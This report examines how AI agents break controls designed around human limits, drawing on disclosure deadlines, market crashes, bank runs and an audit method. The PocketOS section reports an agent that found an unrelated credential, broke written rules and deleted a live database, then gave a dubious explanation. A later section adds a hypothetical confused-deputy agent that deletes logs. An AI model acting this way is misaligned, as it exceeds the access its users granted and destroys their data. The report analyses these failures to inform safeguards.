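The two organizations disagree about whether the period should depend on severity. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much damage a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it, so Project Zero gives every flaw the same period. After a fix, Anthropic will still wait 30 days, down from 45, before sharing full technical details, while Project Zero has dropped its separate installation period. If a maker releases a fix on day 80, users now have ten days to install it before Project Zero publishes, instead of the previous 30. If the fix comes on day 10, they have 80 days, so the new rule rewards early repairs.

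Project Zero's publication dates also no longer depend on whether a flaw has been fixed. The team and the product's maker often needed several rounds of messages to agree on whether it had been, and the team could not keep doing this as its reports multiplied.

### More flaws than maintainers can repair

Anthropic's models found more than 29,000 candidate flaws between spring and October 2026, according to the company's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). People had managed to check about 6,000 of them. The table combines figures from the company's dashboard that Openwall (2026) quoted in May and Anthropic (2026) published in November.

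| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws fixed doubled, but the number still open roughly tripled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three fixes a day. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if no new reports arrived.

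Estimates of the number of fixes vary. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, 15 of them since September. VulnCheck, which sells data about exploited flaws, also questions how urgent the fixes are. It linked 442 entries in the public catalog of flaws to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had exploited two of them. That suggests most of these flaws could have waited longer than 30 days, although attackers may still exploit more.

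The increase extends beyond Anthropic's reports. Epoch AI, a research organization, found that disclosures of severe flaws by 21 prominent organizations, including Microsoft and Apple, spiked in 2026. It thinks part of the cause is almost certainly that flaws have become easier to find.

Models can help with repairs too, and Anthropic tries to include a fix with each report, but maintainers still have to test the fix, release it and deal with anything it breaks. Earlier in the year, Anthropic said the bottleneck was people's capacity to assess flaws and to design and deploy fixes. The company has also left some severe flaws unpublished after its old 90-day deadline passed, and is now giving their maintainers another 30 days. A shorter deadline may therefore have less effect than its length suggests.

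### Three days to install the fix

A software fix protects a system only after its operators install it. On June 10, 2026, CISA (2026) set new deadlines for US federal agencies to install fixes, partly because AI may further shorten the time between the release of a fix and an attack on systems that lack it.

The deadlines depend on whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether strangers can reach the affected system over a public network, whether attackers can reliably automate an attack, and whether it would give them total control. The table shows some of the combinations in CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE*.

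| Flaw and system | Attack is hard to automate | Attackers can automate it |
|---|---|---|
| No known attacks, system not public | Next major upgrade | 60 days |
| No known attacks, public system, limited control | 60 days | 14 days |
| No known attacks, public system, total control | 14 days | 3 days |
| Known attacks, public system, limited control | 14 days | 3 days |
| Known attacks, public system, total control | 3 days | 3 days |

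Automation shortens the deadline in six of the eight combinations of the other answers. If software could quickly attack many systems through a flaw, an agency may therefore have only three days to fix it, even if nobody is known to have exploited it.

CISA relaxes other deadlines so that agencies have time for the urgent work. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency, 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Agencies have 180 days to comply, until December 7, 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for government use, requires the services it covers to follow matching rules by the same date.

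Three days would be much faster than current practice. In 2025, organizations fully fixed 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to fix them was 43 days. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the list, wrote on LinkedIn that he doubted more than a hundred agencies could fix flaws within three days.

For some flaws, even that would be too late. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* puts the average time to exploitation at minus seven days, so attacks often begin before a fix exists. For 88% of 52 prominent flaws that attackers had used, organizations took longer to fix the flaw than attackers took to exploit it. Qualys sells tools for managing flaws. It also chose flaws that had already been attacked, so a typical flaw is less urgent. Its data cover four years, so AI can explain only part of the trend. But if an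 attack comes before a fix exists, a shorter installation deadline can't prevent it, and defenders have to rely on detection or disconnect the affected system.

### Nine seconds to delete a database

On April 24, 2026, a programming agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is the account of Crane, the company's founder, who was using the programming tool Cursor with the model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when a login failed. It looked for another credential, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company, Railway, in nine seconds.

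Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the agent used the API, which deleted the volume immediately.

| Safeguard | What it assumed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 48-hour undo on the website | People would delete volumes there | The agent used the API, which had no undo |
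| Credential kept for managing web addresses | Whoever used it would stick to that job | It gave access to everything, and the agent used it to delete data |
| Separate test and live environments | The user would know which one a command affected | The agent deleted a live volume while working on a test task |
| Backups linked to the volume | Nobody would delete the volume without checking them first | The same command made them unavailable |

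The accounts differ on permissions and backups. Crane writes that every credential had full access. Abdelwahab lists narrower credential types that PocketOS could have used, but concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. Crane restored a three-month-old backup after finding nothing newer, while Railway says it also kept disaster backups elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* confirms that Railway later recovered the data.

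Crane had also given the agent written rules against destructive commands. When Crane asked why it had broken them, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. That reply is weak evidence of the cause, since a language model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. But neither the rules nor anything at Railway stopped the command.

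The same gap can affect people too. Eleven days earlier, a Railway customer trying to fix a fault deleted the wrong volume through the API. In *Postgres volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a Railway employee replies that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. Railway had documented the difference, which was tolerable while most API commands came from scripts written for a known purpose. But an agent can choose to delete something that nobody had considered deleting.

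### Confirmations an agent can't complete

Crane wants services to require confirmation before destructive actions, and suggests making the user type the volume's name. Typing the name slows people down and makes them read it, but an agent can type it as easily as it can send the command. Crane's other suggestion, approval by text message or email, would work better, as long as the agent can't read the messages.

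Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, argues that when an agent deletes a database, the tools are more at fault than the agent. Madden was writing for Prisma, which makes database software. Older versions of its program offered to reset a database, warned that all data would be lost, and let the user agree by pressing one key. Prisma now blocks its most destructive commands when it detects an agent, until a person consents. This will help with agents that are easy to recognize. Requiring a person's consent every time these commands are run would also cover agents that Prisma fails to detect, but it would interrupt scripts that are supposed to delete data.

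Railway now waits 48 hours before making any API deletion permanent, whoever requests it, and keeps the linked backups longer too. The volume still becomes unavailable immediately, so legitimate scripts work as before.

### How long should an undo window be?

By Schwartau's inequality, an undo window must be longer than the time the owner needs to notice a mistake and reverse it. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, so a 48-hour window would have been long enough. But if an agent deletes a seldom-used archive at 5 p.m. on a Friday and the staff return at 9 a.m. on Monday, that window will have closed 16 hours earlier. A week would cover most weekends, but an archive that someone opens once a month needs a window longer than a month.

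A waiting period before a drastic action gives people time to reconsider. An agent told to wait 48 hours may resume the task when the time is up, so the delay helps only if someone else checks the action before then. Railway's website used to email customers a link for restoring a deleted volume, but if an agent handles the customer's email, a person may never see the link. The agent's credential also shouldn't allow it to shorten the undo window or delete the backups.

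Longer windows have drawbacks. The service has to store the data, and sometimes the owner has good reason to destroy it quickly, such as when a file contains stolen passwords. Large numbers of deletions also take a long time to review. If agents make 400 deletions in 48 hours and a person needs six minutes to check each, the checks take 40 hours. Restoring everything to its state on Friday afternoon would be quicker, but would also undo the legitimate work done since then.

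Some actions, such as emailing a customer list to a stranger, can't be undone, so a delay helps only if it comes before the agent acts. A company could hold unusual messages and payments until a person approves them, but holding every message and payment would create another review queue.

Short response times and long undo windows also support each other. An agency that installs a fix in three days has less time to test it, so it needs a quick way back to the old version. Thapa and colleagues include such rollback paths among the limits they recommend for AI systems in critical infrastructure. If one fix in 50 breaks a service, the average interruption per fix is 12 seconds when restoring the old version takes ten minutes, and almost an hour when it takes two days.

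## What did finance learn when machines replaced human traders?

Software took over most trading on US stock and futures exchanges well before AI agents existed. Regulators could reconstruct its failures from exchange records, often to the second, so trading is the best-documented earlier case of automated actors operating under controls built for people. The programs followed fixed rules and could not try a new approach as an AI agent can, but they had the same advantages over people in speed and volume.

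### Twenty minutes on May 6, 2010

In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, US share prices, already down more than 4%, fell another 5% to 6% in minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate US stocks and futures, investigated the crash together. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints the summary of their report.

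A mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. (An E-Mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index.) Its program aimed to make up 9% of trading, based on the volume in the previous minute, and had no limit on price or time:

contracts to sell in the next minute = 0.09 × contracts traded in the last minute

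The program used volume as a proxy for how much the market could absorb. That works when most buyers want to keep what they buy. If the market trades 10,000 contracts a minute, the program sells 900. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 40,000 a minute, the program sells 3,600, although no new buyers have arrived.

| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
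| 2:32 | The program started selling, and high-frequency traders (firms whose software trades very rapidly) were probably among the first buyers |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | Those traders began selling too, and the E-Mini fell about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | They traded over 27,000 contracts but kept only about 200 more than they started with, and the price fell another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds |
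| 2:51 | The program finished selling while prices were rising |
| About 3:00 | Most shares were back at normal prices |

In an earlier sale, the same company used manual orders and programs that took price and time into account, and it needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. This sale took about 20 minutes. But the program sold more than half of its contracts after the pause, while prices were recovering, so the size of the order can't explain the crash by itself. Just before the pause, offers to buy the E-Mini fell to less than 1% of their level that morning.

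CME Group, which runs the exchange, reported that the E-Mini reopened slightly higher after the five-second pause and gained more than 40 points, or about 4%, in three minutes. The pause was too short for a person to work out what was happening, but other programs could reset and new buy orders could arrive. The timing suggests that the pause caused the recovery, but a single case doesn't prove it.

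In individual shares, many firms' trading programs stopped automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could check for bad data. Each pause was sensible, but together they removed most of the buyers for some shares. Some firms went back to trading by hand and had to drop most of the shares they normally handled, because they couldn't keep up with a nearly tenfold rise in volume.

The remaining offers included "stub quotes", prices far from market value that firms post only to meet a requirement to quote at all times. A person would be unlikely to sell a $40 share for a penny, but orders to sell at any price went through automatically. Some shares traded at a cent or less and others at $100,000. The exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels. The existing market-wide circuit breakers, meant to halt trading in a crash, never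 triggered.

The causes of the crash are still disputed. US authorities later partly blamed Navinder Sarao, a London trader who pleaded guilty to placing orders he intended to cancel. Those orders alone seem unlikely to have caused the crash.

### Knight Capital and the 97 emails

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million through a software error that ran for about 45 minutes on August 1, 2012. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the error began when a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers.

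The eighth server still had code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight had reused an old switch to turn on the new code, so on that server the switch turned on the old code instead. The old code was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order. But in 2005 Knight moved the function that counted the filled shares and didn't retest the code, so the server kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, at about 1,500 a second.

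Knight had an early warning, but nobody acted on it. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about an error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account that received unmatched trades, but no software stopped trading when the account exceeded it. Staff were supposed to watch a screen that didn't show account limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight ended up with $6.65 billion in unintended positions. If they had grown at a steady rate in that account, they would have passed $2 million within the first second.

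Staff then tried to fix the error while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code there too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Knight Capital's loss averaged about $10 million a minute over 45 minutes, so an automatic stop after one minute could have prevented most of it, even if nobody had yet found the cause. The SEC fined Knight $12 million (*Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*, Los Angeles Times, 2013), less than 3% of what the error had already cost.

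### Checking an order before it leaves

Knight broke SEC Rule 15c3-5, which the agency had adopted in November 2010 and begun applying in July 2011. The rule requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to check orders automatically before sending them. The checks must stop orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit, and orders whose price, size or repetition suggests a mistake.

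Such a limit has to count outstanding orders. Suppose a broker with a $10 million limit holds shares worth $6 million and has another $3 million of buy orders outstanding. A new $2 million order could bring the total to $11 million, so the check rejects it. If the check counted only completed purchases, the total would come to $8 million and the order would go through. A fast program could then send a hundred such orders before the first purchase appeared in the total. Knight's position limits for its trading groups did not count outstanding orders.

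A limit based on how much the firm can afford to lose works at any trading speed, but someone still has to connect it to the right system. Knight's first review under the rule listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but didn't consider what would happen if the software that sent orders malfunctioned. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when it accidentally traded on test data. It fixed that fault without asking whether other systems could send bad orders.

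### Price bands, kill switches and tests

After the Flash Crash, US exchanges began pausing trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. The pause came too late to prevent the trade that triggered it. In 2013, the exchanges started replacing it with price bands, which block trades outside a set range. For most large companies, the band extends 5% above and below the average price over the previous five minutes for most of the day. If that average is $40, nobody can sell below $38, so no trade can happen at a stub quote of one cent. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

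A price band that moves with the price can fail to stop a gradual fall. A share that loses 1% a minute stays within about 3% of its five-minute average, so it could lose a quarter of its value in half an hour without triggering a trading pause. Some of Knight's orders may have moved prices gradually in this way. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading and the price moved by over 10%, but that move could have been spread over up to 45 minutes.

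A kill switch cancels a firm's outstanding orders and stops it from sending more. Since January 2018, European Union rules under the MiFID II law have required one at every firm that trades by algorithm. These firms must also test new algorithms away from the live market, and check each year that their systems can handle twice the highest number of messages of the previous six months. Their monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds of a problem, in which time Knight, at its average rate, would still have made about 7,400 trades.

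A kill switch also leaves the firm with whatever it has already bought or sold. If a firm buys shares and is about to sell futures to offset the risk, stopping halfway can be worse than finishing. In the Flash Crash, stopping harmed the whole market in a similar way, because many firms' programs stopped trading just when sellers needed buyers.

### What the controls have stopped and what they cost

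The best evidence for pre-trade limits comes from mistakes they only partly contained. On May 2, 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion. The other $189 billion went to a selling algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader canceled the order. Share prices across Europe briefly dropped, and UK regulators later fined the bank about £62 million.

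The controls worked only where the trader couldn't override them. The trader also received a pop-up with 711 warnings, but only 18 were visible without scrolling, and the trader could dismiss it without reading the rest. Like the permission prompts in Claude Code, the pop-up depended on a person paying attention. Pacing the sale also helped limit the amount sold to $1.4 billion, because the algorithm was spreading the order over the day and the trader had time to notice the mistake.

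Price bands have a more mixed record. On August 24, 2015, they triggered 1,278 trading pauses in 471 US shares and funds. Many of these securities were exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares and trade like a share. Firms normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by trading one against the other. The pauses made that harder, so some funds traded far below the value of their holdings. The bands prevented a repeat of the one-cent trades but may have prolonged the confusion.

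A threshold can also cause the rush it was meant to prevent. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused its stock markets after a 5% fall and closed them for the day after 7%. The markets closed early on two of the first four trading days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading. Regulators suspended the rule that night. Investors who feared a closure had good reason to sell before it, though the market was already weak and might have fallen anyway.

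US market-wide circuit breakers, which are triggered by market declines of 7%, 13% and 20%, halted trading four times in March 2020. Trading resumed after each 15-minute halt without a collapse like the 2010 flash crash. This is only modest evidence that the breakers work, because nobody knows what would have happened without the halts. The evidence for firm-level limits is stronger, because a bank can count the orders those limits block.

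### Savings that people leave where they are

Deposits still depend heavily on human habits. A bank lends out most of the money its customers deposit and keeps enough cash and easily sold assets to cover expected withdrawals. International rules known as Basel III set a minimum, the liquidity coverage ratio:

liquid assets / expected net outflow over 30 days of stress ≥ 100%

The rules generally assume that 5% of stable retail deposits will leave in those 30 days, or 3% under some strong insurance schemes. Stable deposits are insured and usually belong to customers with an established relationship with the bank. For less stable retail deposits, the assumed figure is at least 10%. A bank with $8 billion of the first kind and $2 billion of the second would therefore plan for

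0.05 × $8 billion + 0.10 × $2 billion = $600 million

or 6% of its retail deposits. The figure is low because insured customers have little reason to panic and most people rarely switch banks. Insurance would still reassure an agent's user, but the agent would have no trouble opening another account.

Silicon Valley Bank's collapse showed how fast money could move even without AI agents. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of the bank's deposits. The bank expected another $100 billion in withdrawals on March 10, but regulators closed it that day. Withdrawals over the two days would have totaled more than 80% of deposits.

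The bank's customers were mostly companies with balances far above the $250,000 insurance limit, so the 5% figure was not meant for them. The Basel rules assume that 40% of ordinary companies' uninsured deposits leave in a 30-day crisis, and US regulators had exempted the bank from the ratio anyway. The case is weak evidence of how insured households behave, but it shows that 30 days can be far too long a period when customers talk to one another and can make transfers by phone.

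Agents could also cause deposit outflows driven by interest rates instead of fear. The IMF's *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (2024) anticipated tools that instantly move deposits between banks according to the customer's criteria, such as interest or safety. According to 金融界's *智能体银行挤兑”要来了？* (2026), Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo has warned of an "agentic bank run". He notes that US checking accounts pay an average of 0.1%, compared with 3.3% to 5% elsewhere. On $10,000, the difference is $320 to $490 a year, which many people apparently don't think is worth the trouble of moving their money.

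Deposit insurance doesn't prevent this kind of move, because the new account can be insured too. A bank could keep the money by paying more interest, but raising the rate on $10 billion of deposits from 0.1% to 3.3% would cost it $320 million a year. Gradual withdrawals would mainly hurt profits, but there would be a run if many agents acted on the same signal. If agents controlled 10% of the deposits at the bank that planned for a $600 million outflow, and all of them moved their money one morning, the bank would lose $1 billion in deposits that morning.

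The newsletter Fintech Takes describes how AI agents could act in unison even if each considers only its own user's interests, because agents built on the same model are likely to react alike. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, raised similar concerns in a November 2026 speech on *some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*. *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Barr described agents that detect signs of financial strain and move deposits automatically, which would leave banks and regulators less time to respond. Large banks had already found agents trying to act in retail accounts without verifiable permission.

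It is much less clear how soon this could happen. Crosman (2026) reports in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* that technical hurdles and customers' inertia make a mass movement of deposits unlikely any time soon. Some banks are also keeping agents out, as several did when agents tried to make purchases. Slok's employer competes with banks to lend, so it has an interest in the subject. These warnings also don't estimate how much money agents can move today, which a bank would need to know before changing its 5% figure.

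Central banks are also studying AI agents in trading. The Bank of England's tests will cover "herding", in which agents all make the same trades, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the bank, raised a market-wide stop for faulty AI models as a possible safeguard in her speech *Agents of change* (2026), as quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon. In a survey reported by Seers (2026), 52% of finance firms already used agentic AI. In trading, most used autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks, so there is still little experience of AI agents trading with one another.

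### What an exchange has that a website lacks

Several of these lessons also apply outside markets. Knight needed software that enforced a total limit at the last point before an order left, and warnings that led to action. A company whose agents send payments needs the same. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* describes similar controls at the brokerage Robinhood, whose agent accounts keep their money separate, set limits and include a kill switch. But Robinhood leaves the risk with the customer, while Rule 15c3-5 makes the broker responsible for the checks.

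The rest of the system is harder to copy.

| | Stock exchange | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for an action | A licensed member that regulators can fine | Often an unknown account holder |
| Where a control can act | A limited number of connected exchanges | Millions of separate sites |
| How to measure harm | Mostly money and price changes | Money, privacy, safety and wasted time |
| Undoing a mistake | Exchanges can cancel clearly wrong trades | A site can't recall data that someone has copied |

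US shares trade on many exchanges, and in 2010 the New York Stock Exchange's own trading pauses applied only on that exchange. Later pauses worked across the market because regulators could make every exchange follow the same rule. But if one website blocks an AI agent, other websites don't have to block it.

Adrian (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, warns that AI may bring faster trading to private and fragmented markets, where circuit breakers and kill switches may be less effective. Adrian also expects regulators to have trouble spotting agents that learn to collude, because the agents' strategies can change quickly.

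Regulators could create some of the missing structure for payments. Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025) suggests registering the wallets that agents control, capping the number or value of their payments, and preparing powers to cut agents off in an emergency. According to 金融界's *美联储理事Barr称AI智能体或加大未来银行挤兑风险* (2026), Federal Reserve Governor Barr's proposals include confirming the customer's consent to each specific action and putting technical limits on what an agent can do. Registering a wallet would give a payment network something like a licensed member, but it wouldn't restrain an agent that copies a price list or files 5,000 grant applications, because neither task requires a wallet.

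## Which assumptions about people should be audited, and how?

Knight Capital's old code did no harm until the firm reused the switch that turned it on. The European rocket Ariane 5 also failed because it ran old software in new conditions, and investigators identified the assumption nobody had rechecked.

On June 4, 1996, Ariane 5 veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the failure to the unit that tracked the rocket's motion. The unit's software, almost unchanged from Ariane 4, converted a number related to horizontal speed into a format that can't hold a value above 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number stayed safely below that limit, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, and the conversion failed after 37 seconds.

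The engineers had known that such conversions were risky. They identified seven variables that could cause an error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to save computing capacity, because they believed that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. For the variable that failed, that was true only on the old rocket. The engineers didn't explain their reasoning in the code, and the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against that path.

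The fallback rule then made the error fatal by shutting down the unit's computer, as it did after any error. This made sense for a random hardware fault, because a backup could take over. But the backup ran the same software and had failed a twentieth of a second earlier. The calculation wasn't useful during flight, and had stayed on because of an Ariane 4 procedure for restarting a late countdown.

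Each assumption therefore needs a written reason, and someone has to recheck it when the actor changes. A company that records "refunds under $50 need no approval" has recorded the limit but not the reason for it. If it adds "because a clerk makes about 100 a day", whoever replaces the clerk with an agent knows to recheck the daily volume. The board recommended identifying every implicit assumption in the flight software and giving the documents that justify the code as much attention as the code.

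### Watching an assumption instead of waiting for an accident

*A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) builds a monitoring method on the same idea. A leading indicator is a warning sign that a safety assumption has failed or is weakening. For each indicator, the organization records the assumption, how and when to check it, and what to do if it no longer holds. Choosing the response in advance makes it harder to explain away a warning.

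Leveson distinguishes actions that keep an assumption true ("shaping") from actions that prepare for its failure ("hedging"). Suppose a company assumes that employees open only a few files a day. Restricting each login to the files for current projects would be a shaping action, and pausing a login that opens 500 files would be a hedging action. The company could also set a signpost, a foreseeable change that triggers a review, such as letting employees use agents for the first time.

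Leveson's main example is a device that warns pilots of a possible midair collision. Leveson documented the assumptions behind its design while helping to certify it. One was that air traffic might reach a certain density by 1990 and would not exceed it for 20 years. If traffic grew denser than that, engineers would have to redo many calculations. Another was that the other aircraft wouldn't make an abrupt maneuver that kept the warned pilot from avoiding it. Leveson points out that unmanned aircraft could violate that assumption.

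The method is to check whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, without estimating how likely that is. Such estimates can be badly wrong for new technology. Boeing expected one battery incident in 10 million flight hours on its 787, but two occurred in the first 52,000. A great many assumptions could plausibly fail, so Leveson ranks them by how severe the consequences of failure would be.

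Some evidence suggests that the method finds warning signs people miss. When researchers used a version of it at a water treatment plant, they identified 43 warning signs, 37 of which the plant wasn't already using. The staff adopted 14. This doesn't show that the plant had fewer accidents afterward, and Leveson calls for more careful evaluation.

Leveson uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find the assumptions. This hazard analysis treats safety as a problem of control, whereas many older methods look mainly for parts that break. The analyst starts with the losses to prevent and the conditions that could cause them, then maps who controls what and what feedback they receive. For each control action, the analyst asks what would happen if somebody failed to take it, took it when they shouldn't, took it at the wrong time, or stopped it too soon or too late.

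For example, if a refund desk's manager learns of errors from a daily report, the manager's order to stop payments can come a day late even though every part of the system works as designed. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) likewise note in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* that each AI system may operate exactly as trained and still create a hazard. Their analysis covers a simple control system and leaves out groups of agents.

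### Ten assumptions to test

| Assumption about people | Control that depends on it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| They act slowly | An alarm that staff answer within 15 minutes | Run a test agent at full speed and count what it finishes before someone stops it |
| They do a modest amount in total | A limit per minute with no limit per month | Calculate how much one agent could do in a month without exceeding any limit |
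| They get tired and give up | An online form that occasionally approves a false claim | Submit thousands of varied false claims to a copy of the form |
| Each attempt costs them effort | Free applications, comments and reports | Compare the cost of an agent's application with its expected reward |
| They have few identities | A limit per account | Open 20 accounts, record the cost, and see whether the operator can link them |
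| They do one thing at a time | A balance check before each payment | Send 50 payments at once and compare their total with the balance |
| They make different mistakes | A rule that two reviewers must approve | Give both reviewers the same planted errors and count those that both miss |
| They stop at a warning | A pop-up that asks "Are you sure?" | Show the warning to an agent in a test environment and count how often it continues |
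| They fear punishment | Wide access, with a review of the logs afterward | List what only the staff handbook forbids, and see whether software would block it |
| They leave most permissions unused | Access granted by job role | Compare the permissions granted with those used in the past 90 days |

The balance check can fail like a broker's limit that ignores outstanding orders, because the software may check each of the 50 payments against the same balance before subtracting any of them.

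### Permissions that nobody uses

Companies often grant access by job role because working out what each person needs takes time, and a missing permission stops work. When people change jobs or projects end, few employees ask to lose access. Suppose an employee holds 400 permissions and uses 20. The other 380 cause little trouble as long as the employee doesn't know about them, doesn't need them or fears getting caught misusing them.

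An agent with the employee's login can use all 400. If its usual method fails, it may look for another, as the agent that deleted PocketOS's database did. It can also combine permissions. Reading customer records is part of many jobs, and so is sending email, but an agent that can do both can send the records to a stranger. With n permissions,

number of possible pairs = n × (n − 1) / 2

so the 20 permissions in regular use form 190 pairs, while all 400 form 79,800. Most pairs are harmless, but the company has no experience of what happens when someone uses them together.

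Other people can exploit the agent's access too. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber agencies, describes a hypothetical agent that can write to any file so that it can install security updates. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. Security specialists call such an agent a "confused deputy" because someone with little access gets it to do what they couldn't do directly.

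The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, offers the rule of thumb that users shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. That rule would protect the firewall logs if it were applied to each request, but it wouldn't help with the 380 unused permissions, because the employee holds those too. IMDA separately advises giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires, which does address the unused permissions.

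A company can use an access log to find permissions to remove, but 90 days of records can miss one that an accountant needs only in December, so the company also needs a quick way to restore access. An AI agent's log is a less reliable guide because the agent may have used access its task didn't require. Software should also check permission at each action. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a customer support agent whose access the company approved only at startup, so an attacker who later took over one of the agent's components could keep using that approval.

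### An audit in seven steps

1. List the controls, including the implicit limits. For each harmful action, ask what stops someone from doing it 10,000 times. If the answer is "nobody would bother", add that to the list.
2. Find the reason for each number. A cap based on acceptable risk, such as NIST's cap on failed logins, may still work for agents, while a number based on typical use probably won't. If nobody knows the reason, assume typical use.
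3. Replay agent traffic through a copy of the system. Count the harmful actions that get through and the honest ones that the controls stop.
4. Test the fallback rule by switching off a check, overloading it and sending it a file that is too large.
5. Measure the load on people. Multiply the number of items by the minutes each one takes, and plant errors to see how many the reviewers catch.
6. Rank the problems by exposure, so that the largest possible losses come first.
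7. Name an owner for each assumption, and a date or event that triggers the next review. A new model, a new tool or a new group of users should all count as events.

Companies may be tempted to skip the second step and adjust any threshold that gets in the way. Leveson describes how the chemical plant in Bhopal, India, the site of a disastrous toxic gas leak in 1984, turned off the refrigeration for a dangerous chemical and raised the temperature alarm's threshold to match. The alarm could then no longer give early warning. The third step would have found the Ariane fault, since the inquiry board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed it.

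### Auditing a refund desk

A hypothetical online shop has 20 refund clerks. Each makes about 100 refunds a day, averaging $30, and the shop wants to give the work to an agent using a clerk's login. A manager reads a report of unusual refunds every morning, so an error can continue for up to 24 hours.

The auditor lists four controls. Refunds under $50 need no approval, and larger ones go to a supervisor. Software checks each small refund for fraud but approves the refund if the check takes more than five seconds. The fourth control is an implicit limit. Clerks can issue gift cards worth up to $500 without approval, but none has done so in the past year.

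The reasons are mostly about clerks. A former manager decided that requiring approval for small refunds would cost more than clerks' mistakes did. The shop chose five seconds because clerks complained about waiting. Nobody knows why clerks can issue gift cards, though an employee thinks the permission came from an older job role.

The auditor then gives the agent a month of old requests on a copy of the system. The agent can make one small refund a second. Because it sends many requests at once, one fraud check in five takes too long, compared with one in 1,000 for the clerks. In three cases where a refund fails, the agent issues a gift card instead. The system also locks the agent out 14 times, because a security rule treats a login from two computers as a sign of a stolen password. These lockouts are false positives, and the shop would have to fix the rule before the agent could do legitimate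 work.

The agent also sends the supervisor 300 large refunds a day, up from 60. Clerks had been persuading the other 240 customers to accept an exchange, another control that nobody had written down. Each refund takes four minutes to review, so the supervisor's work rises from 4 hours a day to 20. When the auditor plants 20 false claims, the supervisor catches 18 at the old pace but only 11 at the new one.

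To rank the problems, the auditor works out the most the shop could lose in a day:

| Weak point | What limits the loss | Largest loss in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Unused permission to issue gift cards | The supplier issues at most 5,000 a day | 5,000 × $500 = $2,500,000 |
| Small refunds without approval | 20,000 recent orders qualify, once each | 20,000 × $30 = $600,000 |
| Overloaded supervisor | 300 refunds averaging $200, with 45% of bad ones missed | 135 × $200 = $27,000 |
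| Fraud checks that don't finish | 400 of 2,000 refunds a day | 400 × $30 = $12,000 |

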